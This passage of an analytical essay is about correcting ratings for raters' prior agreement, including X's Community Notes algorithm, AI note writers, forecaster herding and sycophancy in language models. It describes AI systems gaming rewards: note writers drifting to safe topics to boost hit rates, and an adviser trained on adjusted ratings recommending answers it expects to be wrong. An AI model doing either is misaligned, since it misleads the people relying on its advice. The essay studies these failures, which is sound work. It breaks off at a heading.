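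A belief induced ten minutes ago may affect ratings less strongly than one an economist has defended for ten years. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that emotional conviction changed both the size and the form of people's bias against arguments they disagreed with. An induced belief might match a natural one in stated confidence but lack that conviction.

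Natural opinions can also include a view about which mistakes are worse, which packets of facts may leave unchanged. MacCoun gives the standard rule for how sure a person should be before accepting a claim:

required probability = cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

An economist who thinks a harmful cap would be three times as bad as a missed opportunity should want to be 75% sure before she supports one. She may therefore oppose caps even if she estimates the same effects as a colleague who supports them. If she also gives lower ratings to advice in favor of caps, the natural slope will include the effect of her values.

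Both possibilities would make the gap between natural and induced slopes misleading. Suppose the panel's natural priors are strongly held but carry no information, with ρ at zero and γ at 0.55, and packets produce only the weaker effect of 0.40. The gap is again 0.15, and the analyst would mistake strong conviction for knowledge. She can check for this by also estimating the slope among economists who read the same recommendation but have different natural priors.

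| | Natural priors, all recommendations | Natural priors, same recommendation | Induced priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed panel | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Uninformed but passionate panel | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

A slope between 0.40 and 0.55 would be ambiguous. It could mean that the panel was both informed and passionate, or that the economists who agreed with good advice were also better at reading it.

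**Resistance.** Experts may not accept beliefs from a packet. Students accepted them about invented issues and dinosaurs, but a housing economist will recognise a one-sided account of rent caps and may discount it or argue against it as she reads. The instrumental-variable estimate then comes mostly from economists whose minds the packets changed, and they are likely to be the least committed. Their γ may be lower than that of colleagues who ignored the packets, and those colleagues' ratings most need correcting, if any do.

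On a yes-or-no question, one of the two packets leads the experts who read it towards the wrong answer. Governments may consult these experts, and showing them the other packet afterwards may not fully undo the effect, since the debaters' new beliefs held up well against an hour of opposing arguments. The analyst could warn economists before they join that some of the material will be one-sided, leave out anyone who is about to advise on the subject, and follow up with those whose beliefs don't return to the control group's level. She could also ask about an invented country, so that nobody is misled about a real policy, but then economists would have no natural priors to compare.

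Researchers avoid most of these difficulties when the judge is a language model. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues trained models to hold beliefs about a fictional character, then had them score arguments for persuasiveness. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, the models gave 6 or 7 out of 7 to a bare assertion of what they had learned to believe, and 1 or 2 to a well-made argument for the opposite. All 15 models showed some bias of this kind. The result matters for developers who use models as graders, but it provides little evidence about the size of γ for economists.

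### After subtracting exactly the right amount

Suppose the experiment works perfectly and the analyst knows that γ is 0.40. Subtracting that effect from the real panel's ratings leaves βT + e. In the worked model, this still lowers the ratings' correlation with correctness from 0.50 to about 0.35.

An extreme case shows why. An economist reads each page of advice only to check whether it agrees with her, then gives it a 7 if it does and a 5 if it doesn't. If she and the adviser are each right 70% of the time, independently, the pages she scores at 7 are right 84% of the time and the pages she scores at 5 are right 50% of the time. Her ratings are pure prejudice, but they are informative because her beliefs are usually right. Subtracting the true agreement effect of 2 points gives every page a 5, which removes all of that information.

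The same subtraction would have improved the ratings in the experiment itself, where ρ is zero. The problem arises because the analyst measured γ on people whose priors were uninformative by design, then applied it to people whose priors are informative.

Preventing the agreement effect has the same drawback as subtracting it. MacCoun reports that telling people to be unbiased did not work, but that Charles Lord and colleagues eliminated the effect by asking people to consider how they would have judged a study if it had produced the opposite results. An analyst could ask economists to do the same and get ratings close to βT + e without any subtraction. Those ratings would still leave out what the economists knew beforehand.

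She can put that knowledge back because she has a record of the natural priors. The best score in the model, R + cA, subtracts γ as bias and adds back a weight *w* = ρσ² / (β(1 − ρ²)) as evidence. Since *w* does not depend on γ, an economist's prejudice does not affect how much that economist's opinion counts. With the numbers from the worked example and ρ = 0.5, *w* is 1.4.

The analyst can't learn ρ from random assignment, so she has to estimate it from questions with known answers, and her estimate may be wrong. The table shows the correlation with correctness for three choices of *w*.

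| What the analyst assumes | w | If ρ is really 0 | If ρ is really 0.2 | If ρ is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors are worthless | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ρ is 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| ρ is 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Assuming that experts are well informed when they aren't causes large errors, because worthless opinions then outweigh the ratings. The modest assumption does fairly well in every column, but it is almost the same as making no correction, since adding back 0.44 roughly cancels the 0.40 that the analyst took off. For single ratings, an elaborate experiment to find γ may therefore leave her with nearly the same scores she started with.

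The experiment is more useful for averages over a large panel, which contain much less noise. For the panel of twenty economists with the same prior and independent noise, the right *w* at ρ = 0.5 falls from 1.4 to 0.07. The analyst can then subtract γ and add almost nothing back, so a good estimate of γ is useful.

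## A public rating system that discounts agreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, discounts agreement among like-minded raters without asking anyone for a prior. Users write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The note corresponds to the advice in the economists' panel, its writer to the adviser and the raters to the evaluators.

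### How the model scores a note

The system began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Its designers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that predicts each rating on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The model multiplies the two viewpoints and predicts a higher rating when their signs match and a lower one when they differ. This product corresponds to the agreement effect in the panel's correction. The note term is the part of a note's popularity that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, and it determines whether the note appears. In the 2022 version, a note needed a term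 of at least 0.40 to appear. Notes at −0.08 or below got the label "not helpful", and those in between needed more ratings.

Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right +1, everyone is equally lenient, and the overall mean is 0.30. Two notes get these invented ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left raters who find it helpful | 81 of 90 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
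| Right raters who find it helpful | 3 of 10 (30%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Helpful share of all ratings | 84% | 75% |
| Average of the two groups' shares | 60% | 75% |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.30 | 0 |
| Shown to everyone? | No | Yes |

The note term is the average of the two groups' shares minus the overall mean, so Note A's 90 raters on the left together count for no more than its 10 raters on the right. An earlier Birdwatch rule required only that 84% of ratings be helpful, so it would have shown Note A and withheld Note B.

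This calculation leaves out the real model's penalty on large terms, which matters most when one group is missing. Suppose only left raters see Note A. Their 90% is 0.60 above the overall mean, and the ratings don't show whether they like the note because it is good or because it leans left. The penalty on note terms is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. With the raters' viewpoints fixed at −1, the model accounts for the 0.60 with the smallest penalty by putting a sixth of it, 0.10, in the note term and the rest in the note's viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on note terms heavier because they thought it worse to show a poor note than to miss a good one.

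### Inferring viewpoints instead of asking for priors

The model estimates the viewpoints that best fit the ratings people have already given, without using labels for who is on the left or the right. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice these viewpoints closely track political ideology.

A viewpoint, unlike a prior, is a general tendency. Two right-leaning raters who rate most notes alike have the same viewpoint, even if only one of them has read the research on vaccines. Community Notes is therefore closer to the selective correction, which removes only what allegiance predicts, than to the panel's ordinary correction. A right-leaning rater's approval of a left-leaning note raises the note term.

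The method needs no survey, so raters have no chance to misreport their priors. But it infers their viewpoints from the same kind of ratings that it then corrects, a weakness it shares with Landy's method for removing halo. The inferred viewpoint also reflects whatever divides the raters most consistently, which may not be politics. If the economists on a panel split mainly between those who knew the recent evidence on housing and those who didn't, the model could treat that knowledge as a viewpoint and discount it. To check for this, an analyst would have to compare the inferred viewpoints with other information about the raters. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) made this comparison for X, using separate estimates of ideology in 13 countries, and found that the algorithm does capture political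 divisions.

### When one side is right

Perhaps Note A accurately corrects a false claim that is popular on the right, and most right-leaning raters reject the correction. An inaccurate note that favours the left could get the same ratings, and the model would give both notes a term of 0.30. The selective correction fails in the same way when the facts support one side. If 80 of every 100 notes with this pattern were accurate, the system would withhold 80 accurate notes to keep out 20 inaccurate ones.

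The system can also lose knowledge when it filters raters. The 2022 version ran the model twice, and between runs it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. They make the system harder to sabotage, but they could also have removed an epidemiologist who saw mistakes that laypeople missed and so kept rejecting notes that both sides liked. If she stayed, the model had no way to give her ratings more weight than anyone else's on notes about epidemiology.

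### Accuracy of the notes that appear

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate. That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the study covered only that subject.

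Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change minds. They showed Twitter users misleading posts, adding a note for a random subset, and asked whether they agreed with each post's main claim. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, notes chosen by the model made people 41% less likely to agree. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made them 22% less likely, no better than the average for all the notes tested. The designers used that survey to pick their algorithm, so the 41% figure may overstate its effect. In a second survey, of 15,935 people, notes made people 26% less likely to agree, but some of those notes had scores too low for X to show them.

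The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Discounting viewpoint also made the chosen notes more popular, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. These results support the discount as a way to find persuasive notes, but they are weaker evidence that it finds accurate ones, since a convincing but mistaken note would also reduce agreement with a post.

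### Accurate notes that never appear

StratNews Global's *Community Notes On X.Com "Failing To Counter False" Claims On US Polls* reports a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election, 209 (74%) did not show an accurate note to all users. CCDH (2024) attributes this to notes on polarising issues needing consensus. The group chose the posts itself, so the percentage may not apply to misleading posts in general.

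Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied all 1.9 million notes that had received ratings by March 2025, and the 135 million ratings on them. They concluded that the system's design causes it to moderate polarising content too little. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which they decided in advance which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes.

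In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta (2026) describes how a changing vote count on the Associated Press (AP) website led to claims that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral election. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none got enough support to appear.

DiResta also says that about 87% of notes never receive a final label, but disagreement explains only part of that. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than the 10 ratings a note effectively needs to be shown. Many notes fail because hardly anyone reads them. Nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge the discount removes, that is, how many accurate notes fail because the model attributes their support to viewpoint.

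### Which party's posts get notes

A system that gives each side an equal say can still flag one side's posts more often. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. Among posts with notes that raters had found helpful, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats. Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users, so their share of users doesn't explain the difference.

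Raters approved 10% of the notes proposed on Republican posts and 7% of those on Democratic posts, according to Wolfson College, Oxford. This difference accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the gap. The rest implies that contributors also proposed roughly 1.6 times as many notes on Republican posts, and the model does not correct for which posts they choose to check. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of 98,685 posts where users had requested a note, found that contributors more often annotated posts by Republicans, while the requests included more posts by Democrats.

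Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misinformation and that bias among fact-checkers can't explain the result. The difference in approval supports this conclusion, because a note on a Republican's post usually needs some support from right-leaning raters. The exact ratio is less certain. It would be higher than 2.3 if Republicans resist accurate notes about their own side more than Democrats do, and lower if contributors look harder at Republican posts.

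### The case for requiring support from both sides

Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes to be both accurate and acceptable to a broad public. They cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side. A correction from a distrusted source may do little good even if it is right. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, but that the features behind this trust limit the system on polarising subjects.

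The designers also argue that the model resists manipulation. If a thousand more left raters all called Note A helpful, the left's share would rise to 99%, but the note term would only reach about 0.35 and X would still withhold the note. Under a simple vote count, those ratings would easily have been enough to get the note shown.

Blocking a note takes less effort. If seven more right-leaning accounts rated Note B unhelpful, the share of right-leaning raters who rated it helpful would fall from 75% to 64%, and the note term would fall to 0.39, just too low for the note to be shown. The filter on raters might catch such accounts if they did this often. Still, simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is highly sensitive to raters' biases, so its resistance to manipulation is at best partial.

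Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a system that depends on agreement between parties might fail to find good notes on contentious subjects and, in an extreme case, work only on trivial ones. But they said they had seen it produce good notes on politics and health. Their defence is strongest for a public label, which loses its value if half the public ignores it. A city council that wants to know whether a rent cap will work has less reason to reject good advice because one party dislikes it.

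### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that write notes to Community Notes, but only people rate the notes. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it with ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI together, rose 86% in about a year.

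The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, comes from the team that runs Community Notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, describe how it pursues a high score at every stage:

- One model predicts which posts will get a note that raters find helpful, and the writer skips the others.
- One of its two writing models has extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.
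- Another model predicts whether raters will find each draft helpful, and the writer discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
- After a note has as few as three ratings, a further model estimates its chances from how raters with different viewpoints have responded. The writer deletes notes that are likely to fail.

This saves the raters' time. The writer produced over half of the notes shown but used only 22% of all ratings. But Miller and colleagues judge the writer by the ratings it learns from, so its success is not separate evidence that its notes are accurate. The first model has a related problem. It discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed but kept about three-quarters of the posts there on which a person's note had succeeded. If accurate notes on divisive posts rarely succeed, the model will learn to skip those posts, and this test won't count them as losses.

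Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their own AI system posted from November 2025 to January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They had instructed the system to use sources from across the political spectrum. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the note terms using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

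Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But critical raters marked the AI notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% and 22.6%, not a significant difference). The AI notes' advantage seems to come from better sources and a calmer tone, not from fewer perceived errors. Critical raters were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

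X lets AI writers write more notes a day if raters found their earlier notes helpful. It calculates a writer's hit rate by subtracting the number of notes that raters found unhelpful from the number they found helpful, then dividing by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Doubling the hit rate can therefore raise the daily number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones from about 5 to 100, which gives a writer a strong reason to avoid subjects on which the two sides disagree.

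DiResta built her AI writer to correct election rumours, but she has begun using it to write about health because it needed more successful notes. Notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, do well. Notes explaining that COVID-19 vaccines are safe, or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, get a hostile reception. This is one developer's experience, and she changed the subject herself. But an AI trained on the same score could learn to make the same change without anyone deciding on it.

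## How the correction can reward contrarian advice

When a developer trains an AI system on adjusted ratings, the correction affects the system's advice as well as its scores. If the correction subtracts too much for agreeing with an evaluator's prior beliefs, the system can score higher by contradicting an economist who rates it, even when it predicts that she is right.

### When disagreement pays

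Suppose an adviser earns V when its advice is right and loses *c* when it agrees with the economist. (Here *c* is a penalty, not the weight on agreement from the worked model.) The question is yes-or-no, the adviser knows the economist's view, and it estimates that she is right with probability *p*. Agreeing with her is worth *p*V − *c* on average, and contradicting her is worth (1 − *p*)V. Contradiction pays more when

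*p* < (1 + *c*/V) / 2

With no penalty, the threshold is 50%, so the adviser does best by giving the answer it thinks is more likely. If *c* is half of V, the threshold rises to 75%, and the adviser contradicts every view it considers less than 75% likely to be right. Suppose V is 10 points, *c* is 5, and the adviser is 70% sure that the economist is right to oppose a rent cap. Agreeing with her is worth 7 − 5 = 2 points and contradicting her is worth 3, so the adviser recommends a cap that it expects to fail.

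A bonus for agreement has the opposite effect. If the bonus is half of V, the threshold falls to 25%, so the adviser endorses any view with at least that chance of being right. The two thresholds are equally far from 50%, but how much each one reduces the adviser's accuracy depends on how good the economist's opinions are. The table shows the adviser's accuracy if its estimates of *p* are correct and evenly spread, from 0% to 100% in the first column and from 40% to 100% in the second.

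| | Economist right 50% of the time | Economist right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for agreement, half of V | 69% | 70% |
| Neither | 75% | 72% |
| Penalty for agreement, half of V | 69% | 61% |

The bonus and the penalty are equally harmful when the economist is uninformed. When she is informed, the penalty reduces accuracy much more than the bonus does, because it leads the adviser to contradict views that are mostly right. The yes-man in the second column is nearly as accurate as an honest adviser, but only because it always repeats the economist's opinion, so she learns nothing from it.

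### Where the penalty comes from

Raw ratings include a bonus for agreement, the agreement effect γ. The correction subtracts the fitted slope *b*, so an adviser who agrees faces a net penalty of *b* − γ. This penalty is zero if *b* equals γ. But when the economists are informed, a pooled slope also includes part of the reading effect, which makes *b* too large and the penalty positive.

If a rating rises by V points when the advice is right, the penalty on a yes-or-no question is V times the difference between how often advice is right when it matches the economist's view and how often it is right when it doesn't. When the economist and adviser are each right 70% of the time, independently, advice is right 84% of the time when it matches and 50% of the time when it doesn't, so the penalty is about a third of V and the threshold is 67%. For the panel that was right 90% of the time, with an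 adviser that was right 80% of the time, the threshold is 83%. The correction therefore discourages agreement most strongly with the most accurate economists.

Training can make a small error larger. Suppose a developer fits the slope, trains the adviser on the adjusted ratings, then fits the slope again to the new advice. The economist is right 70% of the time, as in the second column above. Once the adviser starts contradicting views that are probably right, it is right less often when it disagrees and more often when it agrees. This wider gap in accuracy shows up in the next regression as a stronger effect of agreement, so the correction subtracts more.

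| | Penalty as a share of V | Contradicts views less likely than | Right when it agrees | Right when it contradicts | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction is part of the reward | 0 | 50% | 75% | 55% | 72% |
| After one round | 0.20 | 60% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| After two rounds | 0.30 | 65% | 83% | 48% | 68% |
| After many rounds | 0.40 | 70% | 85% | 45% | 65% |

The first row assumes an honest adviser. The penalty ends up twice as large as in the first regression, and the adviser ends up less accurate than the economist. A city council that knew this should side with the economist whenever the two disagreed, so the advice would never change its decision.

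The adviser can exploit the penalty only if it can predict what economists think. An AI system trained on published economics can guess the usual view of rent caps even if the panel's priors are hidden. The adviser gains most from contradicting the panel when the economists all agree, which is probably also when they are most often right. If only 80% of them hold a view, contradicting it reduces the share who agree with the advice from 80% to 20% and lowers the penalty by only 0.6*c*. With *c* at half of V, the threshold is then 65%, compared with 75% for a unanimous panel and 50% for an evenly divided one.

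A score that measures correctness well can still be a bad reward for training. In the worked model, subtracting exactly γ made the ratings a worse guide to correctness, but it would be a sound basis for training because agreement with the economists' priors would no longer affect the adviser's score. The most accurate score in that model added agreement back as evidence. Training on that score would reward the adviser more for matching those priors than for being right, so the adviser would learn to agree with the economists.

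### Yes-men and contrarians in economic theory

Economists studied both distortions in people before anyone trained an AI system on ratings. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) modelled firms that reward workers for good reports so that they will put effort into finding things out. If a supervisor judges a report partly by her own opinion, a worker has a reason to tell her what she already believes. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because its workers then report honestly, even though they put in less effort.

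The opposite distortion can arise when people want to look capable. Earlier theories explained why an expert who speaks second might copy the first to protect his reputation. Effinger and Polborn's *Herding and anti-herding* (2001) assumes instead that an expert is most valuable when he is the only clever one. If that advantage is large enough, the second expert contradicts the first, because agreeing could at best show that both are clever.

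*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) found a similar motive in the person who receives advice. Decision-makers who care about their reputations contradict others' recommendations too often, and some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome then bias their recommendations, because they expect the decision-maker to overreact against them. An economist who rates advice for pay has less reason to contradict or avoid it than a minister who wants to look independent.

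Competition between advisers can also reward dissent. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen compared two theories of why forecasters might misreport. In one, forecasters want the market to think they are well informed. If the market takes their forecasts at face value, they shade them towards what everyone already expected. In the other, forecasters compete in a contest that only the most accurate can win, which makes their forecasts differ too much from one another. The same forecaster could therefore be too conventional or too contrarian, depending on how others reward him.

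*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, models such a contest among forecasters who all have the same information. A forecaster's pay falls with the square of his error, but those who predict exactly the right figure share a prize in publicity. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that economic growth has a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and that only a prize of $1 million matters to them. If all of them predict 2%, each can expect $5,000, while a lone forecaster who switched to 3% could expect $250,000. They do best to spread out until 50 predict 2%, 25 predict 1% and 25 predict 3%, when each can expect $10,000. To an observer, they would seem to disagree widely, although they all hold the same beliefs about growth.

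Two features of this contest limit the harm it does, and a penalty on agreement has neither. Forecasters gain nothing from being different unless they are sometimes right. And if too many of them predict high growth, low forecasts become more profitable, so the average forecast stays close to the truth. A penalty on agreement pushes every adviser away from the panel's view, however many have already moved away from it. A closer parallel to the penalty is the "Rolodex hypothesis" that Laster and colleagues mention, under which journalists keep calling people with extreme views whether or not they turn out to be right.

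### Evidence that forecasters exaggerate

Laster and colleagues tested their theory on 1,197 forecasts of annual US growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasting firms, which need publicity to attract clients, to differ most from the average forecast, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to differ least. Independent forecasters differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points and industrial corporations by 0.37.

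Firms usually did worse when they departed from the average. Over the whole period, the average beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour "necessarily indirect". Independent forecasters also had the largest errors, which would follow if they either exaggerated for publicity or had worse methods. They may have been overconfident too, an explanation other researchers had proposed for forecasters in general. The type of firm explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts differed from the average.

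In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati developed a test that compares each forecast with both the consensus and the eventual result. Suppose analysts on average expect a company to earn $1.80 a share, and one analyst's best estimate is $2.00. If she publishes $2.00, earnings are as likely to come in above her forecast as below it. If she publishes $2.10 to stand out, they will more often come in below. An honest analyst should therefore overshoot, in the direction of her disagreement with the consensus, half the time. Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts overshot more often than that.

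Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, applied the test to earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005. About 60% of the forecasts overshot. If forecast errors are normally distributed and all analysts exaggerate equally, they exaggerate by about a quarter of the typical error. The tendency to overshoot was stronger for companies followed by more analysts, as expected if analysts were competing for attention.

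Overshooting doesn't prove that an analyst meant to exaggerate, because even if her mistakes are honest, her highest forecasts will tend to be the ones where she erred upwards. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that random differences between forecasters can also mislead common tests in the other direction, making forecasters appear to copy one another. He found little sign that forecasters copied one another or deliberately differed in US surveys of inflation and growth forecasts from 1981 to 2013.

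Other results are mixed. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024. In one of their tests, 51% of cases showed neither herding nor its opposite, in which forecasters exaggerate how much they differ from others. The rest leaned towards exaggeration. They attribute most of the disagreement among forecasters to varied opinions and noise. *Do financial analysts herd?* used a different method on company earnings forecasts and found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to copy each other.

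Forecasters who exaggerate their differences seem to be less accurate. *Forecasting US car sales and car registrations in Japan* reports that forecasters who stayed close to the consensus were more accurate than those who scattered away from it. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found the same pattern in forecasts of new housing construction in Canada and the United States. Some of this may be because weaker forecasters stray further by accident. Together, these studies make it plausible that people exaggerate when being different is rewarded, but they don't measure how strongly an adviser would respond to a penalty on agreement.

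### The value of dissent

There is still a case for giving some reward for dissent. A minister learns little from hearing her own view repeated, but she learns more from an adviser's agreement if agreeing reduces the adviser's reward. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) makes this point about people who choose in turn and can see earlier choices. If people prefer to differ, someone who copies anyway must have strong evidence, so later people can learn more from the choice. A wish to conform has the opposite effect. In the table of training rounds, the adviser's agreement likewise became more reliable, rising from 75% to 85%, but its contradictions became worse than useless.

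Groups also gain from independent opinions. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports randomised experiments on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Seeing other people's forecasts made individuals more accurate but the group's average less accurate, because individuals' errors no longer cancelled out as well. Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, sorted analysts' revisions into five types, including herders, contrarians and independents. The average forecast tended to be more accurate when the types were more mixed, though the study doesn't show that adding contrarians caused the improvement.

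These benefits come from people who have different information or reason differently. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone who really held a minority view stimulated more and better solutions than someone playing devil's advocate. An adviser that contradicts an economist only to avoid a penalty is more like the devil's advocate, but nobody has told her it is playing a part, so she may take its disagreement as evidence.

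A developer can get the useful part of assigned dissent without a penalty by asking for the adviser's recommendation and, in a separate text labelled as such, the best case against it. The economist can then consider the opposing arguments without mistaking them for the adviser's judgment, but she might not use them. Yaniv (2011) found that people who could form their own opinion before seeing the opinions of others stuck to it and failed to use the information those opinions contained.

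### Changing the reward

Rewarding advisers only for accuracy avoids the problem in principle, because an adviser that earns V for being right and nothing for agreeing or disagreeing has no reason to misreport. Policy questions rarely get reliable answers in time, but the few that do can help if the adviser can't tell in advance which they will be. Suppose one question in ten is eventually settled, and a right answer to it earns an extra 10V. This doubles the expected reward for being right, so with a penalty of half of V, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. Each adviser should be rewarded for its own accuracy, because a prize for the most accurate one would recreate the forecasters' contest.

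Another option is to use adjusted ratings to audit advisers but not to train them. The adviser then has nothing to gain from contradicting people, and the developer still knows to look for flattery when raw ratings are high and adjusted ones are low. This follows Prendergast's reasoning about giving up incentive pay. But training still needs a reward, and using raw ratings would bring back the bonus for agreement. If the developer releases only the versions that do best in the audit, a weaker form of the penalty for agreement also returns.

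A cap on the penalty can prevent most of the loss in accuracy, because a small penalty leads an adviser to contradict only the views it considers barely more likely than not to be right. With the economist who is right 70% of the time, a penalty of half of V lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but a tenth of V lowers it by less than half a point. However, the developer sees only the amount subtracted, *b*, and not how much of it exceeds γ, so a low cap on *b* could leave most of the bonus for agreement in place. She could instead limit *b* to the slope among economists who read the same recommendation, which leaves out differences in quality between recommendations.

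Prendergast and Topel (1993) showed in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms with biased supervisors may tie pay less closely to measured performance and rely more on bureaucratic rules. For an AI adviser, shrinking the whole reward wouldn't help by itself, since halving both V and *c* leaves the threshold unchanged. It helps only if the adviser has another incentive to be right, such as training on questions with known answers, because that incentive then counts for more.

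Developers can also test advisers on questions where the economist is known to be right. An adviser that often contradicts her there is either ignorant or contrarian. Easy questions won't reveal much, because a contrarian that needs to be 75% sure she is right before agreeing will still agree when it is 99% sure. The useful questions leave the adviser only 50% to 75% sure that she is right. The test should also include questions on which she is wrong, so that an adviser that always agrees with her can't pass.

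The developer can also check the adviser without knowing the correct answer, by asking it the same question first with the economist's opinion hidden and then with it shown. If the adviser estimates that she is right more often than chance, seeing her opinion should move its answer towards hers or leave it unchanged. An adviser that regularly moves away from her opinion has probably learned that disagreement is rewarded. Movement towards her opinion is harder to interpret, because it could be flattery or a sensible response to an expert.

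## What happened when language models were trained to agree less

Researchers have trained, prompted and edited language models to agree less with their users. In several experiments, the models also became less likely to accept valid corrections. These studies concern agreement with a belief that the user states in the prompt. The panel's adviser never sees the economists' priors, so the results apply to the panel only indirectly.

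### How labellers' preferences turn into agreement

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that she thinks it is Sydney. A *base model*, meaning one that has not yet had feedback training, sometimes endorses her belief and sometimes corrects it. In the formal account by Shapira and colleagues, training on a reward changes how often the model gives each answer. The new probability is proportional to

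base probability × e^(*k* × reward)

where *k* is the strength of the training. If the base model endorses Sydney 30% of the time, endorsements earn one point more than corrections and *k* is 1, the trained model endorses Sydney 54% of the time. If corrections earn the extra point instead, the figure falls to 14%. When training is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Strong training favours the very highest rewards, so a few endorsements with exceptional scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

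The rewards come from labellers, who compare pairs of answers. Only pairs that set an endorsement against a correction can create a gap in reward between endorsements and corrections. The reward favours agreement if the log-odds that labellers prefer the endorsement, averaged over those pairs, are positive, provided the reward model can reproduce the labellers' preferences closely enough.

The reward can favour correction even when labellers choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose labellers compare an endorsement with ten corrections. Against nine of them, they prefer the endorsement 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that 99% prefer it. Labellers then choose the endorsement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds of preferring it are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

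Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

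Labellers may favour endorsements because these seem kinder to the user. They may also share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that matches it. The panel's correction targets this second cause, the agreement effect. Shapira and colleagues expect it to matter most when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, but they did not test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift what labellers reward. They propose a way to detect this but present no data. If they are right, subtracting agreement would leave that bias in place.

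### Holding agreement at the base model's level

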